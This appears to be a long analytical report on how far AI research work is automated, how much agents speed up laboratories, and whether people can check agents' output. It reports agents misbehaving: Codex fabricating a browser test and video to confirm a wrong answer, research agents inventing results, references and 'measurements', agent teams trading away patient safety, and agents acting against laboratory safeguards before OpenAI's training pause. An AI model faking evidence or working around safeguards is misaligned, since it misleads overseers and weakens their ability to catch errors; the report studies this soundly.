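| Entry-level task | State of automation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in research infrastructure | Mostly automated | OpenAI's researchers say agents excel at it and ask colleagues less often, but there is no published success rate |
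| Watching training runs | Mostly automated | 79% of tasks finished unaided |
| Improving a method when a reliable score exists | Mostly automated on small models | The automated alignment researcher and recent benchmarks |
| Typical delegated tasks of two to eight hours | Assisted | 35–46% finished unaided |
| Writing inference and serving code | Assisted, with frequent help | 25% finished unaided |
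| Applying a result to a larger model or different data | Assisted | Mixed results on small models, no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Explaining a strange result | Unclear | Success is hard to establish, so few measurements exist |
| Handling everything in an entry-level job | Not automated | Anthropic's February judgement, which METR considered poorly supported, and no newer test of the same question |

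People still have to check work that is mostly automated. If agents finish 79% of monitoring tasks without help, a team that delegates 50 a week can expect about ten to fail or need help, and it may not know in advance which ten. But a few people can handle those ten, whereas the team once needed someone to watch all 50 runs.

Of the two published success rates for agents, the one for inference code is by far the lower, even though a laboratory can fairly easily measure whether such code is fast and gives the right outputs. This fits poorly with the idea that agents take over whatever is easy to check. Part of the reason may be that the code has to work with particular chips and with a large private system that the agent hasn't seen in training. An automatic check lets an agent try again but doesn't teach it how the chips and the system work, so a newcomer who has spent a year on the system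 may still be the quicker choice.

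## How much faster research has become

An agent that finishes a task unaided speeds up research only if the task needed doing. The figures that laboratories can collect most easily don't account for this. Agent running time, for instance, measures effort rather than output, so an agent that works all night without making progress adds far more to it than one that fixes a crash in ten minutes. Yet when OpenAI reported 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day, Kahn called it "more than three days of research output".

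Lines of code measure something the agent made, but a program of 2,000 lines may do no more than one of 200, and some of the most useful changes make a program shorter. Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research, because experiments produce the results. But the count gives a five-minute test the same weight as a two-week run, and it falls when an agent persuades a researcher to drop a hopeless idea. OpenAI adds that as agents take over the easier tasks, the pace of research increasingly depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and neither count measures those.

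### Speed uplift and value uplift

Researchers measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises output, in two ways. Speed uplift compares the time someone spent on their tasks with the time the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift compares the value of what they produced with that of what they would have produced in the same time without AI.

Speed uplift and value uplift can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour of a 40-hour week getting an agent to build a dashboard of the team's results, and does everything else by hand. Building the dashboard by hand would have taken 40 hours, but it is worth only as much to the project as an hour of ordinary work. Without AI, the week's tasks would have taken 39.5 + 40 = 79.5 hours, so the speed uplift is 79.5 / 40 = 2.0. The week's output is worth 39.5 + 1 = 40.5 ordinary hours, so the value uplift is 40.5 / 40 = 1.01.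 The researcher could accurately report working twice as fast, even though the project is only half an hour further along than it would have been without AI.

Value uplift can exceed speed uplift if AI lets someone do valuable work they couldn't have done otherwise. METR expected speed uplift to be larger, and asked about both in a survey published in May 2026. Between February and April, 349 technical workers answered, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students.

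METR asked respondents three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median value uplift was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, while the median speed uplift was 3. Looking back, the median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

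METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, which should have agreed more closely. Someone who would have needed two months to do the same work should also say that they would have produced about half the value in one month. METR also examined the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that even this was more a gain in quantity than in value.

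Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who replied at a much higher rate, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suggests this may be because they knew about its earlier research, in which people badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

### METR's trials with developers

In a trial in early 2025, METR recruited 16 open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. AI made them about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

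The slowdown no longer applies, because the models were much weaker then and the developers had less practice with them, but people may still overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers thought they were working at about 1.2 times their speed without AI, when the true figure was about 0.8, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the 2026 survey were equally wrong, their reported value uplift of 1.4 to 2 would really be 0.9 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and people who have used agents for months may judge them better.

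METR began a second trial later in 2025 that might have settled this, but METR (2026) reports that significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence could make the trial understate the speed-up. For example, if half of all developers worked three times as fast with AI and the other half gained nothing, the average speed-up would be twofold, but the trial would find none if everyone in the first half declined.

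METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Timing the work also became harder, because when a developer has three agents working on three tasks at once, it isn't obvious how much of the hour to count toward each.

The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The refusals are also evidence, since these developers turned down money to avoid working without AI. But they may have refused partly because AI makes the work more pleasant, which is different from getting more done.

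### What eight times as much code implies

With no reliable trial to go on, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use the amount of code researchers produce to estimate their uplift from AI. Kwa's July 2026 note, whose assumptions some colleagues dispute, starts from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa treats research output as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If coding used to take a share β of the time, and AI helps with nothing else, then

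uplift = 8^β

Kwa assumes that coding used to take half the time (β = 1/2), which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. That share is a guess based on what the people Kwa asked found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. The uplift would be 2 if coding used to take a third of the time, and about 1.7 if it took a quarter.

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. This assumption matters very little, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, they will spend less time coding. To have produced eight times the code, they must then have AI that makes coding far more than eight times as fast, which leaves them a lot of time for thinking. If code can replace thinking, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount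 of code.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when the amount of code has grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is near that. Kwa also suggests that AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code that a large experiment depends on. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

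A more serious doubt is whether a line of code still represents as much work as it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026, and that AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began. Wordier code therefore can't explain much of the later rise, unless agents became wordier once people no longer had time to read their code.

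Some of the new code may also be barely useful. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. Researchers may also be writing more code because it has become more fun. Kwa thinks such effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and settles on about 2.5. That seems too confident, because either moderate wordiness in the code or the assumption that coding took a third of researchers' time is enough to lower the estimate to 2. However, AI surely helps with more than code, which would raise the estimate. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, 2.83 would become 3.2.

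All of this assumes that researchers use the extra code well. A reader of Kwa's note objected that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress, and that the gain was mostly in engineering execution. This looked much lower than Kwa's estimate, but both could have been right. As Kwa points out, the two estimates measure different things, because progress also depends on compute. By Redwood Research's formula, staff who work 2.5 times as fast make research about 1.7 times as fast. If larger training runs supply a third of progress, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

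### Anthropic's pace of progress

By August, Anthropic was much less sure that the speedup was below 2x. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below 2x, and it thought exceeding 2x was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

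METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

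The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make progress since then look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

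A single larger model can raise the score once without anybody doing research faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that such a jump at Mythos could fit the public models alone. A jump alone does not fit the data once the unreleased models that METR included are counted. But LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep fits the same data quite well. On that reading, research has sped up, though by less than METR's headline figure.

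Progress in AI capability can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration by finding a better way to train models.

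METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, outsiders can't judge the 80% estimate.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, points out that models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms, and faster research speeds up only the algorithmic improvements. If training runs used to supply a third of progress and still grow at the old rate, algorithms must improve (2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double. If training runs supplied half, the factor is 3.

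Developing better algorithms in turn requires both labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of 1, labour must rise by the square of these factors, or roughly six- to ninefold. Cotra widens the range to four- to ninefold because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is an uplift of perhaps tenfold.

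If AI alone accounts for METR's 80% increase in the pace of progress, and training runs supplied a third of the earlier progress, then AI has made algorithms improve 2.2 times as fast. The labour uplift is then 2.2² = 4.8, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra observes that an uplift of 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift at about 12. This is weak support, because METR's first trial showed how wrong such reports can be, and the staff may have been thinking of speed instead of value. A tenfold uplift would also be a bigger change than having ten times the staff, because it would be as if each researcher could fit ten days of work into one without having to coordinate with nine new colleagues.

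### OpenAI's experiments and code

OpenAI published output figures in November for code, experiments and its own version of the capability index. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's charts as showing that agent use had grown about 900% since July and that code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

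In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had risen through 2026 and in August were the highest since its records began in January 2025. It noted that available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not have been the main cause. If Grendel1209 has read the later chart correctly, the rise slowed just as agent use was growing fastest.

Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. The argument is that OpenAI's models are not far behind, so similar agents should have produced a similar acceleration there unless OpenAI is pursuing a very different strategy. The flat count is hard to reconcile with the expectation that agents speed up research by running many more experiments, but it fits the view that chips are the bottleneck.

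But research could speed up even if the number of experiments stayed flat, because agents might help researchers choose better experiments or use the additional compute to run larger ones. A capability index would reflect these gains, so it measures progress better than either count. The index lags, though, because a better idea raises the score only after the laboratory has trained a model that uses it.

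Agents might also help researchers come up with ideas faster than they can test them. Suppose a team used to think of 10 hypotheses a month and had enough chips to test 5. With agents it thinks of 20 but can still test only 5, so its backlog grows by 15 a month instead of 5.

The growing backlog could be a good sign if it lets the team pick better hypotheses to test. Otherwise, the additional hypotheses are worth very little. The team runs five experiments a month either way, so counting experiments can't show whether its choices have improved.

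### What researchers would give up to keep agents

OpenAI also tried to measure how much researchers value agents. According to its November report, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents.

These answers imply a fairly modest uplift. Suppose agents multiply everyone's labour by u, and a team would do as well with agents and 60% of its people as with all of its people and no agents. Then 0.6 × u = 1, so u is 1.67. For compute, the uplift depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, then 0.7 × u = 1, so u is 1.43. Both estimates are well below Kwa's 2.5 for Anthropic and further below Cotra's 10.

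The headcount estimate could be too high or too low. A manager who had to lose 40% of a team would try to keep its best people, so the team would lose less than 40% of its labour, and the implied uplift would be smaller than 1.67. But researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues they like, even hypothetically, and so undervalue agents.

Losing agents now could slow a team down by more than agents have sped it up. A team that has reorganised its work around agents and is out of practice at coding by hand would slow down badly if the agents disappeared tomorrow, even though it might have got nearly as much done if it had never had them. The researchers' answers are closer to estimates of that slowdown than of the speedup from having agents.

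In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The choice was hypothetical, and some respondents gave figures above 100% of their estimated wage. METR considers the evidence weak and suggests making the choice real in a future survey by taking away some people's access for a month, which would give people reason to think harder about their answers.

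Even so, the hypothetical choice has an advantage over asking people how much faster they work, because laboratories have to divide money between chips, staff and agents, and researchers have some experience of what a team can do with less of each. If OpenAI repeated the question every few months, a change in the answers would be informative even if they were consistently too high or too low. Differences between teams would also be useful, for instance if safety researchers would give up much less than pre-training researchers.

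### Proposed measures of research automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They think the measures would be most useful together, because each has weaknesses.

| Measure | What it would add |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | An early sign of which tasks agents could take over |
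| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result |
| Tests in which an AI tries to sabotage research | The share of attempts that a company's monitoring catches |
| Evaluations of misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch the agents |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | A direct measure of progress |
| Staff surveys | Gains by task and team, such as safety compared with pre-training |
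| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is moving from doing research to directing it |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing the work to instructing and reviewing agents |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | How many errors get past people |
| Incidents in which AI subverts real research | How often agents misbehave in practice |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether laboratories need fewer people, and whether the best are pulling ahead |
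| Division of compute between activities | Whether more of it goes to running agents |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether laboratories are replacing labour with capital |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much independence laboratories give their agents |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful for estimating how much faster research has become. If a laboratory had records from before agents, they would replace Kwa's guess that coding used to take half of researchers' time. The share of time now spent coding would also help estimate the elasticity between coding and other work. In Kwa's model, the elasticity is 0.5 if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and 2 if they spend 83%. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on researchers' screens, but this would raise privacy concerns and miss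 the thinking researchers do away from their screens.

A drop in the compute needed to reach a given performance would measure progress more directly than the amount of code or number of experiments does. If a laboratory needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. But this measure can't show whether people or agents found the improvement, and needing less compute to reach 50% on a benchmark doesn't mean that anyone can reach 80%.

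Staff surveys are the cheapest option. To improve them, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may give less biased answers than employees judging their own work. Comparing people with and without AI would be more convincing, but might run into the same refusals as METR's second trial.

Headcount is easy to misread, because researchers can become more valuable before their work is fully automated. A laboratory whose agents do most of the junior work might hire more researchers to direct them. Compute's share of spending is also ambiguous, since it could rise just because a laboratory wants larger training runs.

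Companies may be unwilling to publish some of these figures, though OpenAI's November report covered how its researchers spend their time and how agent use compares with labour costs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Even a trusted outsider can have trouble getting such figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

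## Whether people can check the work they direct

A wrong result adds as much as a right one to counts of code and experiments. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, missing one failure in five made delegation slower than working by hand. The value of agents to a laboratory therefore depends partly on how well people can check the agents' work.

### Why research is harder to check than code

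Code often comes with a test. If a function should sort a list, a program can run it on a thousand lists and see whether each comes out in order. A research result is usually something nobody knew beforehand, so there is no right answer to compare it with. Suppose an agent reports that a new data filter raises a model's mathematics score from 60% to 64%. The report could look exactly the same in each of these cases:

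| Problem | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test set | The training data included some of the test questions | Searching the training data for them, or using new questions |
| Weak baseline | The agent tuned the new method but not the old one | Tuning both equally |
| Chosen seed | The agent tried several random starting points (seeds) and reported the best | Running both methods again from new seeds |
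| Invented log | The training run never took place | The machines' own records |

All of these checks take longer than reading the report, and tuning the baseline properly can cost as much as the original experiment.

Asking the agent for more evidence doesn't always help. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes asking Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After some obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Still suspicious, he tried to reproduce the bug by hand and couldn't. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake failure.

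This is one incident, with a model from 2025, and Codex's next answer was correct. Luu says the agent still saved him a lot of time. But the test and the video made a wrong answer more convincing, and he found the problem only through a check that didn't use anything the agent had made.

According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report also criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for shoddy AI output. These complaints don't show how often agents get things wrong, but they come from people who use the agents every day.

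Errors can also spread before anyone finds them. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. Mathematics is one of the easier fields to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof.

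### What inspectors found in 117 papers

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what agents produce when nobody directs them. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics, from compilers to computer vision. The agents were Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Kimi Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given only brief guidelines, each agent chose its own questions, ran the experiments and wrote three papers on every topic, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

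An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference averaged 5.42, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate. But the reviewer was bad at telling good papers from weak ones. Human reviewers had scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. It recommended 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Since ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, the probability that a paper it recommends is one that people accepted is

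(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) = 41%

A favourable review therefore raises that probability only from 32% to 41%.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs, and the average score of each agent's papers fell. Finally, two of the researchers compared each paper with its files and found three kinds of failure: fabricated results (including false references), experiments too small to support the claims, and experiments that departed from the plan.

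| Share of papers with the problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too small | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Departures from the plan, such as a missing baseline | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The code for one Kimi Code paper generated "measurements" by randomly varying benchmark scores that had been typed in beforehand. A Claude Code paper reported tests on 87 benchmarks, but its files covered only 20. Another did not cite a very similar earlier study or include a comparison with it. An expert reading only the manuscript might have noticed this omission, but finding the other two problems required opening the files.

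Codex had the cleanest record partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper and often called the work a pilot study. Kimi Code planned 13 experiments per paper but took the least time, at 4.1 hours per paper compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code. A manager who compared the plans with the running times might have become suspicious of Kimi Code's work without reading any code.

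Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Codex's average score fell slightly when it repeated eight of the topics on more powerful chips. The models date from early 2026, though, and a researcher directing the agents could have corrected a poor plan before they ran it. Laboratories probably see lower error rates now. The weakness of manuscript-only review is less likely to have gone away, because better models also write more convincing papers.

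### When output grows faster than review

Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 100 results a week, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones and never reject a right one, so they accept 84 results, 4 of them wrong. Output then triples, but the number of reviewers stays the same, so they have a third as much time for each result and catch only half the errors.

| | Before | After |
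|---|---|---|
| Results a week | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong results | 20 | 60 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 30 |
| Results accepted | 84 | 270 |
| Accepted results that are wrong | 4 (5%) | 30 (11%) |
| Chance that a project using five accepted results relies on a wrong one | 22% | 45% |

The laboratory has three times as many correct results but 7.5 times as many undetected errors. Whether it is better off depends on how much harm an error does. If each correct result adds 1 unit of value and each undetected error subtracts X, the week's value changes from 80 − 4X to 240 − 30X. The laboratory gains as long as X is below 160 / 26, or about 6. An error in an internal chart may well do less harm than that, but one that influences a large training run could do far more.

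More accurate agents would also help. If reviewers still caught only half the errors, the agents' error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 9% to bring the share of wrong results back to 5%.

These numbers are invented, and the real catch rate at a laboratory could be higher or lower. But reviewers are under pressure. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI.

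### Reruns by a second agent

A second agent can repeat an experiment without taking much of anyone's time, but to help, it would have to notice errors that the reviewers missed. If it caught half of those 30 errors, 15 of 255 accepted results would be wrong, or 6%.

Early tests are encouraging. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a system that compares an agent's paper with its code and then runs the code. It was effective at finding inconsistencies between the two in its creators' experiments. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes agents that ran new experiments on researchers' original code. They found, for example, that one paper stated a setting that its released code did not use. However, no person checked those runs, and the programs that supplied the reference answers shared some software with the checker, so a fault in that software could have caused errors in both.

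Many experiments are also hard to repeat. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of the 24 systems it examined had released code, but it warns that a link to code is not enough without the environment, scripts and data. It also recommends that a system not be the only one to approve its own claims.

Scores also depend on which agent reviews the work. In ResearchArena, the same 117 papers received an average score of 2.9 from Codex, 4.0 from Claude Code and 5.7 from Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues found that the differences came mostly from how strict each agent was in general, not from agents favouring their own papers. A laboratory that relied on one reviewing agent could therefore change how many results it accepts just by switching models.

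An exact rerun also repeats some errors. The Kimi Code program with typed-in scores would produce much the same numbers again, and a leaked test set would still affect the results. The second agent has to read the code as well as run it, and has to change something, such as the seed or the test questions.

### Tests fixed in advance

People can also decide what would count as success before the agent starts, so that nobody can choose a test to suit the result. OpenAI's field report *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) covers eight research software projects. The agents often expressed confidence in work with clear errors. The strongest checks compared the new program's output with something outside the program, such as an existing tool's output or the known answers for simulated data. The teams described their own projects and may have left out failures, but OpenAI has little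 commercial reason to exaggerate how much checking its agents need.

A research team can check an AI system's work by planting a known answer. To test a filter for near-duplicate documents, the team could add 1,000 duplicates to the data and count how many the filter removes. This would show whether the filter works, but not whether removing duplicates improves the model.

For software, testing may replace review. Luu used to work at Centaur, a chip design company where colleagues did not review each other's code by default. Instead, about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. He says this produced much higher quality than any review-based process he has seen. But a chip has a specification to test against, which a new research question usually lacks.

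The tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Tests also cover only what their writers thought of. The agents in *From Prose to Properties* had to record the unused setting as inconclusive because nobody had written a rule in advance for judging it.

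### Samples and logs

Reviewers who can't read 300 results carefully could read 50 chosen at random. If 10 of those were wrong, the error rate for all 300 would probably be between 11% and 33%. Most of the errors would remain, but the laboratory would know roughly how far to trust the other 250 results.

Even a small sample can identify an unreliable agent. At the rates found in ResearchArena, a sample of five Kimi Code papers would include about four whose results or settings didn't match the files, while a sample of five Codex papers would usually include none. Sampling is much worse at finding one expensive mistake, since a sample of 50 from 300 has a one-in-six chance of including it. It therefore makes sense to sample routine work but check everything a large training run depends on.

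Full logs make these checks less work, because an inspector can see what the agent ran without repeating it. They are less useful if the agent can edit them or produce its own version, as Luu's video showed. In ResearchArena, reviewing agents could read the files but not change them. Records from the machines, such as how long each chip was busy, are harder to invent than a results file. But someone still has to read the records, and *From Prose to Properties* points out that even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice what a test left out.

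### Putting someone in charge

The best evidence for naming someone responsible comes from teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents to teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

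No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and meet the cost target, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that treated nobody else would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

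The teams generally gave up more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing a model alone, or testing a team of its copies on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how the team will behave.

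Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, or to fix a harmful result when they found one. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. The same three behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, so diffusion of responsibility may not fully explain it.

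Mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, was more effective. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document of safety requirements written by the manager. The document alone did not lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

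A research project could fail in the same way. One agent might approve the data filter and another the training code, while neither checks whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. But all the agents in the study were Claude models, none was doing AI research, and the two goals were incompatible by design. The results are a good reason to give one person or agent both an overview of a project and the power to change it, but they don't show how many research errors this would prevent.

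### What OpenAI's training pause cost

Checking results is not enough to make delegation safe, because agents have at times acted against safeguards in laboratories' research systems. One such case led to the two-week RL pause described earlier. OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July 2026 and later restored it with tighter restrictions.

Computing power for RL fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the RL computing on models in the class of Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest, went to testing safety and security changes. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned RL runs were still on hold, although smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

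Further restrictions on Astra from 7 August reduced total RL computing power by only an estimated 2%. Astra-class models lost 59% of their RL computing power in a week, and other models gained about 85% of what they lost. OpenAI also reports that the other models' computing power rose by 17.2%. If Astra-class models started with 1 unit, they lost 0.592 and the others gained 0.85 × 0.592 = 0.503. Since that was 17.2% of what the others had before, they had started with 2.9 units. The total therefore fell by 0.089 out of 3.9 units, or about 2%.

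OpenAI's report doesn't estimate how long the pause or the restrictions delayed any model. A week of RL on a weaker model may be a poor substitute for a week on Astra, so a lab that has to stop its most important runs can fall behind even if nearly all its chips stay busy.

### Who answers for errors and who counts as an author

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that agents do not qualify as authors because they can't be held morally responsible for their contributions. He also rejects calling them scientists. In his view, scientists who use agents must supervise them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research from other scientists and the public.

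One objection is that authorship also gives credit for doing the work. If an agent had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, a person who only approved it gets credit for something they didn't do. Disclosure partly solves this, because readers can see what the agent contributed even if it isn't listed as an author. Many developers already disclose part of this. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that for 88% of the systems it examined, the developers stated where people took part.

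Answering questions about the research is harder, because it requires the scientist to understand the work. If checking a result properly takes half an hour, checking 300 a week takes 150 hours, which is full-time work for nearly four people. One director could sign off on all 300 but could not explain most of them. Taking Pennock's duties seriously would therefore limit how much work one person can direct, unless checking becomes much faster.

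Laboratories don't publish much of their work, so taking responsibility for it often means approving a change. The Rundown AI describes an example from Anthropic where Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer is responsible for that decision, even though Claude did the rest. But if the laboratory gives its engineers only a minute for each approval, whoever set that workload shares responsibility for the errors the engineers miss.

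Someone also has to maintain the work once it is in use. OpenAI's report on scientific computing warns that agents make it easy to produce many similar versions of the same tool, which leaves fewer experts to maintain each one. Two of the teams contributed their changes to the original projects. Another tool moved to new maintainers because its original project had been abandoned. The report advises anyone who releases a separate version to give it a clear owner and a credible maintenance plan.

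## What has happened to junior research jobs and pay

Laboratories need people to review and maintain agents' work, but mostly experienced people. If a laboratory hires experienced researchers for this and gives the routine work to agents, newcomers may have no way to enter the field. The evidence on whether this is happening is much better for American workers in general than for those at AI laboratories.

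### Hiring at the laboratories

The number of new researchers with less than two years' experience, the number of interns and residents who got permanent jobs, and newcomers' pay would help show what has happened to junior jobs. In September, OpenAI reported in detail on its researchers' agents, code and experiments, but gave none of these numbers. A laboratory's total headcount wouldn't be enough, because a fast-growing laboratory can hire more people every year while taking fewer straight from university.

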